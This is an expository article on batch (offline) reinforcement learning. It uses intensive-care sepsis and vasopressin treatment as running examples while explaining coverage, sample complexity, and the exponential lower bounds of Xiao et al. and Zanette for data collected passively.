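# Passive data and active experimentation in batch reinforcement learning

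## What batch reinforcement learning is and what makes data passive

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions, where each decision affects both the immediate outcome and the situation in which the next decision is made. In its textbook form, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting after it observes the result of each action. In batch reinforcement learning, also known as offline reinforcement learning, the program instead receives a fixed set of recorded data and must find a good way of acting from those data alone. Early research mostly assumed that the learner could interact with its surroundings. According to RL Theory's *Introduction*, a chapter of online lecture notes, people had to think about data collected before learning starts when they tried to use the methods in industry.

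### A course of treatment as a series of decisions

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a convenient example because doctors treat it through a series of decisions and researchers have modelled it often. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into a model small enough to store as a table. It divides each hospital stay into four-hour blocks. The *state* is the patient's condition during a block, sorted into one of 713 categories, and three more states mark how a stay ended. The *action* is one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The *reward*, given only at the end of the stay, is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

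One patient's stay is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, written H. Recorded stays averaged about 13 blocks. The model is a *Markov decision process*, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This is a simplification for real patients. Choudhary and colleagues warn that a rule based only on the current state may change the vasopressor dose abruptly, which can harm a patient, and that nobody should draw medical conclusions from their model.

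A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its *value* is the total reward it earns on average over an episode:

$$v^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H \,\right]$$

Since the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for everything else, the value of a treatment policy here is the share of patients who would survive under it. In the ICU-Sepsis model, the doctors' policy, as estimated from the records, has a value of 0.78, and the best possible policy has a value of 0.88. Finite data is usually not enough to learn the best policy, so theorists settle for an *epsilon-optimal* one, whose value is within epsilon of the best. The doctors' policy is epsilon-optimal for epsilon = 0.1 but not for epsilon = 0.05.

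*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to a narrower clinical question, when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. The action is a yes-or-no choice every hour for up to 120 hours. The reward combines death in hospital with hourly changes in blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. The paper also uses a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With its γ of 0.99, a reward 100 hours away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Some of the theory covers episodes with no fixed end and uses the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), in place of H.

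### Why institutions learn from records

A program that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and in an intensive care unit those mistakes can harm patients. Frost and Harris (2026) write in *Insulin4RL* that medical researchers usually train and test such programs on old health records because of this risk, and that ethical and practical barriers keep prospective trials scarce. Kalimouttou and colleagues had a similar motive, because randomised trials offered little guidance on when to start vasopressin.

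Experimenting while learning can be impractical or dangerous outside medicine too. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee et al., 2021) lists education and autonomous driving as examples. A school that tries a bad order of lessons sets a class back by weeks, and a car that tries a bad manoeuvre can kill someone. Even safe experiments may be too expensive or technically awkward. Using old records creates no new danger, but they may not contain what a learner needs. Driving data, for example, typically come from human drivers and so cover only what those drivers did (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*).

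### Four ways of getting data

Most hospitals have *inherited records*. Frost and Harris assembled 376,310 decisions about insulin from the records of 12,209 intensive-care patients, treating each blood glucose measurement as a point when a clinician could maintain, change or stop the infusion. No one made those decisions to teach a program. Often no one knows exactly what rule the clinicians followed, and a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both a treatment and its outcome, can make the records misleading no matter how many there are.

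An institution can do better by writing down a *logging policy* before it collects any data. A hospital might decide that, for the next 2,000 patients in septic shock, doctors will start vasopressin with probability one half in certain states and never in others. They would record every state and action, and analysis would begin only after the last patient. An ethics committee can read the full plan before the first patient arrives. Xiao and colleagues fix the policy so that stakeholders can approve it. A fixed logging policy can still depend on the current patient's condition, but not on how earlier patients fared.

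With a simulator, a learner can collect data without treating patients. In *state-action sampling*, the learner picks any state and any action and draws a next state from the right probabilities, as often as it likes. It can therefore study a rare condition without steering a patient into it. Xiao and colleagues find it hard to imagine a realistic use of this method without a simulator. The ICU-Sepsis simulator can be sampled at any of its states and actions, but its probabilities come from the same hospital records, so it cannot supply information the records lack. State-action sampling can also produce situations that never occur. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include being on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself.

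In *active data collection*, the learner uses the results so far to choose what to try next. After 50 patients, the hospital might drop a dose that looks harmful and try a promising one more often. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting tension between exploration (trying things to learn about them) and exploitation (using what already seems to work). Active collection can still require a lot of data. When Choudhary and colleagues let five standard algorithms experiment freely on their simulated patients, the algorithms took between 105,000 and 387,000 episodes to converge, many times the number of real patients whose data was used to build the model. These were general-purpose algorithms, and methods designed to explore efficiently may need far fewer episodes.

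*Passive data* are data whose collection did not respond to what was being learned. They include inherited records and data from a logging policy fixed in advance. The fixed logging policy is the most favourable case that a cautious institution could approve beforehand, because the institution can choose how much to randomise, make sure that doctors record whatever they act on, and know the probability of every action. If even the best such plan needs an impossible number of patients, no one can promise that inherited records will do with fewer. They sometimes might, because records left by excellent doctors can contain more examples of excellent treatment than a randomised plan would produce, but an institution can count on this only if it already knows that the doctors were excellent.

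### Collecting data and computing a policy

In batch learning, Xiao and colleagues separate the problem of designing the data collection from the problem of computing a policy from the resulting data. With inherited records, the design is already fixed, so only the second problem remains.

Much of the earlier theory is about how well an algorithm can do when the data meet some stated standard of quality. Xiao and colleagues objected that these results don't show how to choose a logging policy that meets the standard, or whether one exists. The logging policy matters because even an excellent algorithm can't make up for records that never include the decisive treatment.

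*Off-policy evaluation* is the related task of estimating, from data collected under one policy, how well another would perform. A hospital that cannot experiment to find a policy usually cannot experiment to test it either, so it must use its existing records for both.

### Counting what the data cover

In a small problem, the quality of the data depends largely on how many times each action was recorded in each state. A simplified version of the vasopressin decision, with invented numbers, might have three states, two actions and 1,000 recorded decisions.

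| State of the patient | Wait | Start vasopressin |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure steady | 600 | 3 |
| Blood pressure falling | 250 | 50 |
| Organs failing | 15 | 82 |

Write N(s, a) for the count in one cell and N(s, a, s′) for the number of those decisions after which the patient was next in state s′. The obvious estimate of the probability of moving to s′ is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

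Suppose 50 patients started vasopressin while their blood pressure was falling, and 30 of them had steady pressure at the next decision. The estimated probability of steady pressure is then 0.6, and a different outcome for one patient would change it by 0.02. In the cell with three patients, a different outcome for one patient would change the estimate by about 0.33. The simplest way to compute a policy, the *plug-in method*, is to fill in a whole model with such estimates and then find the best policy for that model as if it were true.

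*Coverage* is how often the data contain the states and actions that a policy of interest would visit. It depends on the policy as much as on the data. The 1,000 decisions above cover a policy of waiting until organs fail fairly well, but barely cover a policy of starting vasopressin while pressure is still steady. Weak coverage is a problem because the policies worth discovering often depart from current practice. The rule that Kalimouttou and colleagues learned would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in three further sets of records, whereas the doctors started it in 31%.

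Real datasets have far fewer examples per state-action pair than the invented one. ICU-Sepsis has 17,825 pairs of a living patient's state and an action. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, report that only 2,238 of them, about one in eight, have more than 20 examples in the records. More balanced treatment would not have solved this. Some 17,000 patients with 13 decisions each make about 220,000 decisions. If doctors had spread these evenly, each pair would have had 12 or 13 examples, and every pair would have been below the threshold.

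For the other 15,587 pairs, the makers of the model had to invent an outcome, so they assumed that a rarely tried action works like the average of the well-recorded ones. Alif and colleagues compared this with the opposite assumption, that a rarely tried action kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 under the first assumption and 0.01 under the second. Even the doctors' estimated policy falls from 0.78 to 0.42, because it takes at least one rarely recorded action in nearly half of all episodes.

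*Sample complexity* is the smallest number of observations or episodes with which a learner can guarantee an epsilon-optimal policy with a stated probability, say 95%. The guarantee must hold for every problem of a given size. Researchers prove an upper bound by exhibiting a method that meets this guarantee with that much data. They prove a lower bound by showing that, with any less data, every method fails on at least one problem. A high lower bound therefore describes the worst case, which the sepsis problem may or may not resemble.

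### When the table is too large

Tables soon become impossible. Kalimouttou and colleagues described each hour of a patient's stay by 14 changing measurements, and ten levels for each would already give 100 trillion states, nearly all of which no patient has ever been in. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that estimates values from features of the state and action. In the linear case the formula is

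$$q(s,a) \approx \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

where q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards, the φ's are d known features such as age or lactate level, and the θ's are weights to fit to the data. A neural network does the same job with a more flexible formula. Either way, what happened to one patient now informs the estimate for similar patients. The price is an assumption about which patients are similar, and where there are no records, there is nothing to check it against.

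Most methods also rely on *bootstrapping*, which means estimating the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. (This is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name.) The calculation starts at the last decision and works backwards. The value of a dose at noon is the reward in the next block plus the estimated value of the best action at four o'clock, averaged over the states that may follow. This lets a learner combine the first half of one patient's treatment with the second half of another's, and so assess a course of treatment that no single patient received. It also carries errors in later estimates back into earlier ones. Che separates the noise of limited data, which more records reduce, from the error of a formula that cannot represent the right values, which more records do not reduce. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value at each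 step adds to the error, because with little data an action often looks best when its estimate happens to be too high.

Xiao and colleagues note that if each patient needs only one decision, passive data collection, which cannot respond to results, is about as effective as active collection. This changes when each patient needs several decisions in a row. Some states may arise only after one particular sequence of treatments, and a fixed logging policy reaches them only when it happens to produce that sequence. An active learner that has found a promising first step can repeat it and use the remaining patients to find the next. Xiao and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of episodes a fixed policy needs grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

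## Proof that a logging policy fixed in advance can need exponentially many episodes

Suppose a learner knows only that a problem has S states, A actions and a horizon of H decisions. To guarantee an epsilon-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of episodes that grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Xiao and colleagues proved that every logging policy fixed in advance, including the best one, can need exponentially many episodes, no matter which method is used to compute a policy from the data.

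The institution chooses its logging policy before it knows what the actions do, and for every policy it could choose, there is some problem of the given size on which that policy fails. Which problem this is depends on the policy. Any single problem has a logging policy that suits it very well, one that mostly follows the best treatment, but the institution would already have to know the best treatment to write that policy down.

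The bound gets large quickly. With the 25 dose combinations of the ICU-Sepsis model and stays of 13 blocks, A^H is about 1.5 × 10^18, more than ten million times the number of people who have ever lived. This is a worst case, and sepsis may require far fewer episodes.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári remarked in 2015, without a formal proof, that evaluating one policy from data recorded under another must take exponentially many episodes. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2021) proved an exponential gap between batch and online learning when values are estimated from linear features. Xiao and colleagues showed that such a gap exists even when the problem is small enough to store as a table, and worked out the exponent.

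### A chain built like a combination lock

The proof uses a chain of states that works like a combination lock, an example that goes back to Whitehead in 1991. In a medical version, a hospital wants to know whether a new protocol with H steps is better than usual care. At each step, exactly one dose continues the protocol, and any other dose switches the patient to usual care from then on. Patients who complete the protocol do somewhat better or somewhat worse than patients under usual care, and nobody knows which.

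The steps are states s₀, s₁, …, s_{H−1}, and one more state, z, stands for usual care. In each step, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to z. No action leads out of z. Every reward is zero except the one for taking the right action in the last step, and that reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean either +2ε or −2ε. This gives two versions of the problem that differ only in the sign of the mean. If the mean is positive, the best policy completes the protocol and has a value of 2ε. If it is negative, the best policy avoids completing the protocol and has a value of 0.

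The person constructing the chain must still choose which action leads onward in each state. Because the logging policy is already fixed, they can choose the action it takes least often there. If the hospital's plan gives dose X with probability 0.7 and dose Y with probability 0.3, then Y continues the protocol. With A actions, the least likely one has probability at most 1/A.

The hospital might try to avoid this by drawing a complete treatment plan at random for each patient, so that the choices at different steps are correlated. The corrected version of the paper, *The Curse of Working with Policy-induced Data in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021), extends the proof to such mixtures of policies. One picks the rarest action among all patients in s₀, then the rarest action among those who went on to s₁, and so on. At most 1/A of the patients who reach each step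 still go on to the next.

### The proof

An episode shows the final reward only if the logging policy takes the right action H times in a row. The probability of this is at most A^(−H), so a dataset of m episodes contains, on average, at most m/A^H observations of the final reward.

Let q be the probability that the learner's chosen policy completes the protocol. The policy's value is 2εq in the positive version and −2εq in the negative one, so its loss compared with the best policy is 2ε(1 − q) in the positive version and 2εq in the negative one. Xiao and colleagues' definition of success requires a loss strictly below ε. The learner must therefore choose a policy with q above one half in the positive version and below one half in the negative one, which amounts to guessing the sign. Setting q to exactly one half fails in both versions, because the loss is then ε.

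How well the data reveal the sign depends on how much the two versions differ in the data they produce. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, it is half the squared difference between their means. The means here differ by 4ε, so each observation of the final reward contributes 8ε². Everything else in the records has the same distribution in both versions and contributes nothing. Hence

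$$D \le \frac{8m\varepsilon^{2}}{A^{H}}$$

The last ingredient is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can tell two distributions apart. For any event E,

$$P_{+}(E) + P_{-}(\text{not } E) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-D}$$

where P₊ and P₋ are probabilities in the positive and negative versions. Let E be the event that the learner chooses a policy with q below one half. Then E is a failure in the positive version, and its opposite is a failure in the negative version. The two failure probabilities add up to at least ½e^(−D), so one of them must be at least ¼e^(−D). The learner breaks its guarantee if that number is δ or more, which happens whenever

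$$m \le \frac{A^{H}\,\ln\!\big(1/(4\delta)\big)}{8\varepsilon^{2}}$$

A guarantee thus requires more episodes than this. (For δ of one quarter or more, the formula gives no useful bound.)

The argument holds even if the batch learner knows the whole chain, including the right dose at every step, as long as it doesn't know the sign. The number of episodes required is so large because so few patients complete the protocol, and neither a better algorithm nor more computing power would increase how many do.

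### The same chain with a fixed policy and with an active learner

With two doses, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we have A^H = 2^20 = 1,048,576, ln(1/(4δ)) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and 8ε² = 0.08. The bound is therefore about 21.1 million episodes.

Under a policy that gives each dose with probability one half, about 20 of those 21 million patients would complete the protocol. That is too few, because the inequality in the proof is not tight and understates the number needed. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0.2 or −0.2. For the average of n outcomes to have the right sign 95% of the time, 0.2√n must be at least 1.645, so n must be at least 68. The hospital would need about 71 million patients to expect 68 completed protocols. Noise in the outcomes accounts for only part of this number, since even a 95% chance of seeing one completed protocol would take 3.1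 million patients.

An active learner can start on the same chain without knowing the path or the sign. It gives the first patient dose X. If this ends the protocol, then Y must be the right dose for the first step, and every later patient gets Y there. If X was right, the learner keeps it and tries a dose at the second step. Each failure reveals the right dose for one step, so the learner has at most 20 failures. At the last step, it recognises the wrong dose by a reward of exactly zero. It then sends about 70 patients through the whole protocol to learn the sign, so it needs about 90 patients in total.

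The table gives the same calculation for other lengths, still with two doses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Steps | Lower bound for any fixed logging policy | Fair coin at every step, for 68 expected completions | Active learner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 136 | 69 |
| 5 | 644 | 2,176 | 73 |
| 10 | 20,600 | 69,600 | 78 |
| 20 | 21 million | 71 million | 88 |
| 40 | 22 trillion | 75 trillion | 108 |

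With A doses instead of two, the active learner fails at most (A − 1)H times, so the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the length of the chain. This learner is designed for a chain in which the same dose always has the same effect. Without this restriction, learning takes more episodes, but the number grows only polynomially in S, A and H for some general active methods.

### Why the exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H

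The chain needs a separate state for each step and one more for the dead end. With six states it can have only five steps, however long the episodes last, so the lower bound is A^5/ε², apart from the factor for δ. Xiao and colleagues found a logging policy that always does about as well as the lower bound allows, so no other construction can be much harder, even one that passes through the same few states repeatedly.

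Their logging policy is a mixture of *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With S states and A actions, there are A^S such policies. At the start of each episode, the institution draws one uniformly at random and follows it until the episode ends.

In a discounted problem, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so on average one episode in A^S follows an optimal policy from start to finish, however long the episode is. The odds can be better in short episodes. By the t-th decision, the patient has been in at most t different states, and the policy drawn only has to agree with the optimal one in those states. The probability of this is at least 1/A^t. So at the t-th decision, the mixture visits any given state-action pair at least 1/A^min(t, S) times as often as the optimal policy does.

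From this Xiao and colleagues derived an upper bound for the plug-in method, which fills in a model from the recorded counts and then solves it. Apart from logarithmic factors, it suffices to have

$$m \approx \frac{S^{3}\,A^{\min(H,S)+2}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^{4}\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

episodes, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. They remark that the same technique works for a fixed horizon. It follows that batch learning is feasible if either the number of states or the horizon stays small, and that trouble starts when both grow together.

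Xiao and colleagues proved the same upper bound for a *pessimistic* method, which assumes the worst model compatible with the data. They don't expect it to do much better than the plug-in method in the worst case. The chain is a clear example, since no way of handling the estimates can make up for outcomes missing from the data.

The two bounds grow in the same way, but their values are far apart. For a chain with 21 states, the factor S³ alone is 9,261. When discounting sets the horizon, the exponents also differ by more than is apparent from the formulas, because the two proofs cut off the future at different points. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound uses a horizon of 160 steps and the upper bound uses one of 755. This difference disappears when the number of states is smaller than both horizons. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they could not close the gap between their bounds.

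They also left open whether randomising at every decision is good enough. The original paper claimed the upper bound for a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability each time, because it treated this as the same as the mixture. The corrected version withdraws the claim and gives a small example of the difference. Suppose doctors can continue or stop a treatment at each decision but can never restart it. If they flip a coin every time, about one patient in a million is still on the treatment after 20 decisions, compared with half of patients if they draw a policy once per patient.

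This example doesn't prove that flipping a coin at each step needs exponentially more data. In a Markov decision process, continuing the treatment has the same effect whenever the patient is in the same state, so the learner can observe that effect at the first decision. Still, of the hospital's two plans, only drawing a whole policy for each patient has a proven upper bound on the data needed.

### Habits

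Suppose the logging policy chooses afresh at every decision and doesn't give all actions the same probability. Then the lower bound gets worse. One can build the chain from the states in which the policy neglects some action most, and in place of A^H the bound contains the product

$$\frac{1}{p_0}\times\frac{1}{p_1}\times\dots\times\frac{1}{p_{H-1}}$$

where p_i is the probability of the least likely action in state s_i. Xiao and colleagues concluded that uniform randomisation is the best choice. Strictly, what they proved is that it gives the smallest lower bound among policies that choose afresh each time. For mixtures, they don't know whether uniform randomisation is best.

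Doctors' habits strongly affect how often even a short sequence of actions appears in the data. If doctors take the needed action 5% of the time, five such actions in a row occur about once in 3.2 million episodes. If they chose by flipping a fair coin, the sequence would occur once in 32. Of the roughly 17,000 patients whose records were used to build the ICU-Sepsis model, about 530 would have gone through the sequence with the fair coin. With the 5% habit, the chance that even one of them would have is roughly 0.5%.

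These figures assume that each departure from habit is independent of the others. Real departures may go together, because one hospital may follow an unusual protocol throughout while the rest never do. If 5% of patients are in such a hospital, one patient in 20 completes the sequence, however long it is. For finding good sequences of treatment, consistent differences between doctors are therefore worth much more than occasional lapses by each of them. (Whether the patients in different hospitals are comparable is another matter.)

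### Good logging policies

Xiao and colleagues showed that improving on a logging policy is, in general, no easier when that policy is already good. The same exponential bound applies even if the logging policy is 2ε-optimal and the goal is an ε-optimal policy, so that the learner only has to halve the shortfall. In the ICU-Sepsis model, for example, the value of the doctors' policy is 0.10 below the best possible. Knowing this figure alone would not guarantee that a learner could reduce the shortfall to 0.05 with any feasible amount of passive data.

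The chain already provides the example needed for the proof. A logging policy that hardly ever completes the protocol has a value of almost zero, and the best possible value is at most 2ε, so the logging policy is nearly optimal even though it behaves nothing like the best policy.

Far fewer patients are needed if the logging policy *acts* like the best policy. Suppose it takes the right dose 95% of the time at each of the 20 steps. Then 36% of patients complete the protocol, and about 190 patients are enough to learn the sign. The records need to cover the best policy, as other theorems assume, and a high average reward does not make up for poor coverage.

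The distinction matters for how researchers test their methods. Xiao and colleagues found that the promising results on benchmarks of the time almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data contain many near-copies of the best behaviour. They consider this unrealistic and think it steers the field towards algorithms that exploit it.

### Tasks without an end

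Xiao and colleagues proved that no finite amount of passive data is enough when the goal is to maximize the average reward per step over unlimited time. They altered the chain so that its last state leads to the rewarding state only with a small probability p, and otherwise back to the start. Delay does not affect a long-run average, so if the reward is positive, it is worth pursuing however small p is. But for any given amount of data, p can be chosen so small that the data almost certainly contain no reward. With discounting or a fixed horizon, a reward that takes so long to reach hardly matters, and a finite amount of data is enough.

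The infinite bound is weak evidence against passive collection in particular, because an active learner would also fail if p were small enough. Even an active learner who knew the entire path would need about 1/p passes along it to see the reward once.

### Why one-step problems and simulators escape

If each patient needs only one decision, the problem is a *bandit*, and passive collection loses little, as Xiao and colleagues noted. In the table above, the coin-flipping hospital needs 136 patients for a chain with one step, and the active learner needs 69. For any bandit, if an active learner would use n patients in total, a passive plan can give each of the A treatments to n patients. Its records then contain every result the active learner could have observed. Passive collection therefore needs at most A times as many patients.

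In the worst case, the difference is even smaller. If all the treatments are about equally good, an active learner cannot drop any of them early and has to try each one about 1/ε² times, because any treatment it neglects might be the best. A passive plan with equal groups needs more trials only by a logarithmic factor.

With A actions available at each of H decisions, there are A^H possible action sequences. A logging policy fixed in advance must cover all of them to record whatever data an active learner might ask for. Active learning saves at most a factor of A for one decision, so over H decisions the saving can grow to A^H.

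State-action sampling, where the learner can draw an outcome for any state and action directly, avoids this multiplication. The 20-step chain has 21 states and two actions, which makes 42 pairs. Drawing 68 outcomes for each pair takes 2,856 draws and reveals both the path and the sign. For discounted problems in general, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier results by which the number of draws needed is, apart from logarithmic factors, about

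$$\frac{S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

They also proved a lower bound of the same form for learners that return a policy whose choice depends only on the current state. The product S × A appears because a plan that spreads its draws evenly gives each state-action pair 1/(SA) of them, whereas in the chain the decisive pair may appear in only one episode out of A^H.

Such a sampling plan can also be fixed in advance, so fixing the plan doesn't by itself make exponentially many samples necessary. A logging policy can need exponentially many episodes because real patients also all begin at the start of treatment, and a late state can be observed only by taking the actions that lead to it. An active learner can reach late states more often by repeating the early actions that worked, and a simulator can be started partway through treatment.

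### How much real tasks resemble the chain

The chain is arguably contrived, because its builder looks at the logging policy and puts the reward where that policy is least likely to go. Diseases don't adapt to hospital protocols in this way, and doctors' habits reflect knowledge about what works. But this objection is weaker than it appears for inherited records, because any improvement on current practice must include actions that doctors take too seldom.

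The number of these unusual actions needed in a row matters more than the length of the episode. If a good policy differs from normal practice at only two steps, and doctors take the needed action 5% of the time at each, one patient in 400 shows the combination. Deciding when to start vasopressin is an even milder case, since each patient starts the drug only once and doctors already start it fairly often. When the change is that simple, the data can be adequate even if episodes are long.

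It also matters a great deal whether mistakes are permanent. Some are, since a crash ends a drive and some complications rule out later treatments, but exponential growth doesn't require dead ends. If each wrong dose sent the patient back to the first step, choosing doses by a fair coin would take about two million decisions on average to get 20 right in a row. If a wrong dose instead left the patient at the same step, and there was time for 60 decisions, the same method would complete the protocol in more than 99% of episodes. Tasks that allow another try, such as many routine dose adjustments, are much closer to this last case.

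Real tasks also tend to have more than one acceptable action. For example, neighbouring doses often have similar effects. If five of the 25 dose combinations were good enough at each of 13 steps, choosing at random would succeed once in 1.2 billion episodes instead of once in 1.5 × 10^18. That is still far more episodes than any hospital could collect.

Survival, like the chain's reward, is known only at the end. Doctors also see blood pressure and other measurements along the way, which would help an active learner find the path. Knowing the path isn't enough for a passive learner, as the proof shows, because it still lacks observations of the final outcome. Intermediate measurements help it only to the extent that they predict that outcome, so that patients who completed half of the protocol provide some evidence about the whole.

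Finally, the chain treats each state as unrelated to the others, whereas a doctor would expect similar patients to respond similarly. Function approximation can use such similarities, but Xiao and colleagues showed that having features does not by itself remove the exponential lower bound for discounted problems. Even if a linear formula with d features represents the value of every policy exactly, the bound still holds with d in place of S.

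## Proofs for large problems, where values must be generalised from features

The chain in the combination-lock proof is small enough to store as a table, but most real problems need function approximation. A linear formula has only d unknown weights, one per feature, however many states there are. If the formula is right, a modest amount of data should determine the weights, and therefore the value of every action in every state.

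This works when each patient needs only one decision. With 21 features, exact measurements in 21 independent directions determine all the weights. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) starts from the fact that if the data cover all directions well, the number of noisy measurements needed grows only polynomially with d, the number of features.

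*Realizability* is the assumption that the formula can represent the true values. The weaker form assumes this for only one policy, usually the best one, and the stronger form assumes it for every policy. The formula need not be linear. In general, the learner has a set of candidate value functions, and realizability means that the true one is in the set.

### An oracle chooses the data

In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette gave the batch learner far better conditions than any hospital could. An oracle that knows every problem the learner might face, but not which one it will be, chooses the state-action pairs to query in advance. For each query, the learner sees the exact reward and the exact probability of every next state, as if it had infinitely many samples there. The values of the best policy are also exactly linear in the features. Zanette proved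 that, even so, the number of queries must grow exponentially with d for some problems.

The cause is bootstrapping, which ties the value of one state to the value of the next. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1, so that the value is θx for some unknown weight θ. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to a state where the feature is x/γ. The value of the action is the reward plus γ times the next value, so

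$$\theta x = 0 + \gamma\,\theta\,\frac{x}{\gamma} = \theta x$$

This is true for every θ, so the learner has seen the exact reward and next state but has learned nothing about the weight. The cancellation is possible only when x/γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, an action with x above 0.99 always reveals something about the weight, because no next state has a feature large enough to cancel it.

With several features, write φ for the feature vector of the recorded action and φ′ for that of the next one. Each record then gives the learner one equation,

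$$(\varphi - \gamma\varphi')\cdot\theta = r$$

so it measures θ along φ − γφ′ and not along φ. Suppose there are two features and the oracle picks two perpendicular vectors, (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). If the next states cancel the horizontal parts, both records measure the vertical weight, and the horizontal weight could still be anything. More queries may cancel in the same way. The exceptions are queries whose horizontal part is larger than γ, and these lie in a small cap at the end of the horizontal axis. For γ = 0.99, the cap extends about 8 degrees from the axis.

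The oracle isn't told which axis matters, so it must place a query in every possible cap. A few dozen evenly spaced queries are enough in two dimensions, but in 21 dimensions less than one part in 10^18 of all directions lies within 8 degrees of a given axis.

### The hidden cap

Zanette's example for the task of finding a good policy has only three states: a start, a middle and an end. In a medical version, a doctor can give either a mixture of d drugs or a known treatment worth ½, which ends the episode. A mixture is a vector a of d non-negative doses, with Euclidean length at most 1. The ideal mixture w has length 1 and is unknown. The inner product a·w measures how close a is to w.

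A mixture leads to the middle state with probability a·w/γ (or 1, if this is larger than 1), and otherwise the episode ends. In the middle state, the doctor chooses a mixture again, under the same rules. The problem has two versions. In the positive version, the reward for a mixture is a·w − γ when this is above zero, which happens only inside the cap around w. In the negative version, the reward is always zero.

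In the positive version, giving w forever earns 0.01 per step when γ is 0.99, for a discounted total of 1. The value of any mixture a is a·w. Outside the cap, for example, the mixture earns no reward but has probability a·w/γ of leading to a state worth 1, which is discounted by γ because it comes one step later. In the negative version, all mixtures are worth 0. The values are linear in the doses in both versions, so realizability holds. The right choice at the start is w in the positive version and the known treatment in the negative one, and the wrong choice loses ½.

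Outside the cap, the two versions produce identical data. The transition probabilities do reveal w, so the batch learner can usually work out from the data exactly where the oracle should have looked, but by then it cannot collect more.

An online learner needs d + 1 policies. The first d each give one drug on its own at a dose of γ, and the probability of reaching the middle state is the corresponding component of w. The last policy gives w, and the learner can identify the version from whether the reward is 0.01 or 0. These counts assume exact probabilities. If the learner saw only individual patients, it would need about 1,000 for each of 21 drugs, or about 21,000 in all, to locate the cap well enough.

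### The size of the bound

Each query rules out only the directions within a certain angle of it. Dividing the space of mixtures by the volume of one such cone gives the bound

$$n \ge \frac{2^{-d}}{I_{1-\gamma^2}\!\left(\frac{d-1}{2},\,\frac12\right)}$$

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which here equals twice the share of the ball that one cone takes up. The factor 2^(−d) appears because doses can't be negative. For d = 21, the bound comes to the following.

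| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Queries fixed in advance, at least | Policies for an online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 33,000 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 280 billion | 22 |

(The simplified formula in the main text of the paper gives about 10^13 for the last row. It contains an exponent of 2.5 where the proof in the appendix arrives at 3.5, so the exact expression is the safer one.)

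The bound depends heavily on the horizon. It barely separates the two kinds of learner at an effective horizon of 10, and the cap is small enough to be hard to find only when the horizon is long.

### Why the combination lock does not imply this

The combination lock is hard only because patients rarely reach its decisive state, so a simulator makes it solvable even with a sampling plan fixed in advance. In Zanette's problem, the decisive action is available at the first decision of every episode, but it is hard to know which of infinitely many actions to take.

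A simulator doesn't help if its use is fixed in advance. Zanette proved that some problems are then exponentially hard, even if any state and action can be queried directly and the values of every policy are linear, which is the stronger form of realizability. Under the same assumption, an adaptive learner with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples if it uses least-squares policy iteration, an older method that runs fresh simulations for each improved policy.

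The batch learner will also solve the lock eventually if the hospital treats enough patients under the same plan. More patients don't help with the hidden cap, because more samples at the same points only repeat what the learner already knows exactly. The classical statistical method for choosing the best points at which to measure a linear formula selects at most d(d + 1)/2 of them, or 231 for 21 features. Zanette showed that even with infinitely many samples at those points, the batch learner can do no better than guessing in some cases.

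The difficulty disappears when episodes have a fixed length and feedback is exact. Cancellation requires the same unknown weights on both sides of the equation, which happens only when episodes have no fixed end. With a fixed length, the learner has separate weights for each step and can find them by working backwards. The last step has no next value, so with d features, d queries in independent directions give its weights. At the step before, the learner already knows the next value and can subtract it, so another d queries are enough. An episode of 100 steps with 21 features therefore takes 2,100 queries.

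This method may not work on a discounted problem cut off after a few hundred steps, because the shortened problem need not have linear values. With one step left in the hidden-cap problem, a mixture has zero value outside the cap and nonzero value inside it, and no linear formula fits that.

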